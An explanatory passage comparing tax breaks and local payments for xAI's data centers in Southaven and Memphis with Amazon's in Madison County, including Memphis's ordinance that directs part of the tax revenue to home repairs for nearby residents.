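| | xAI in Southaven | Amazon in Madison County | xAI in Memphis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales tax on equipment | Exempt for ten years | Permanently exempt | Exemption available, but unclear whether xAI has it |
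| Property tax | Reduced by an undisclosed percentage | Reduced, with higher payments if Amazon misses its targets | Normal rate on a low valuation |
| Local payments | No published estimate | $28 million expected in 2027 | About $25.5 million for the first tax year |

Memphis also passed an ordinance in 2025 that directs the 25 percent share to communities within five miles of a data center. The first year's plan includes $1.4 million for home repairs and $500,000 for paid cleanup work, according to the Tri-State Defender. By November, the repair program was offering forgivable loans of up to $25,000 (Hackett, 2026, *City Uses Data Center Tax Revenue to Assist Memphians with Home Repair*). Some council members wanted more for residents' health. Southaven doesn't appear to have a similar rule for the people who live near xAI's power plant.

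Southaven's discounted tax could still bring in more than Memphis's normal rate if DeSoto County values the equipment close to its cost. On $15 billion of new equipment, the discounted tax, one-third of the normal amount, would be about $91 million in the first year. But if the county taxed only about 18 percent of the announced investment, as Memphis did in 2025, the payment would fall to roughly $17 million.
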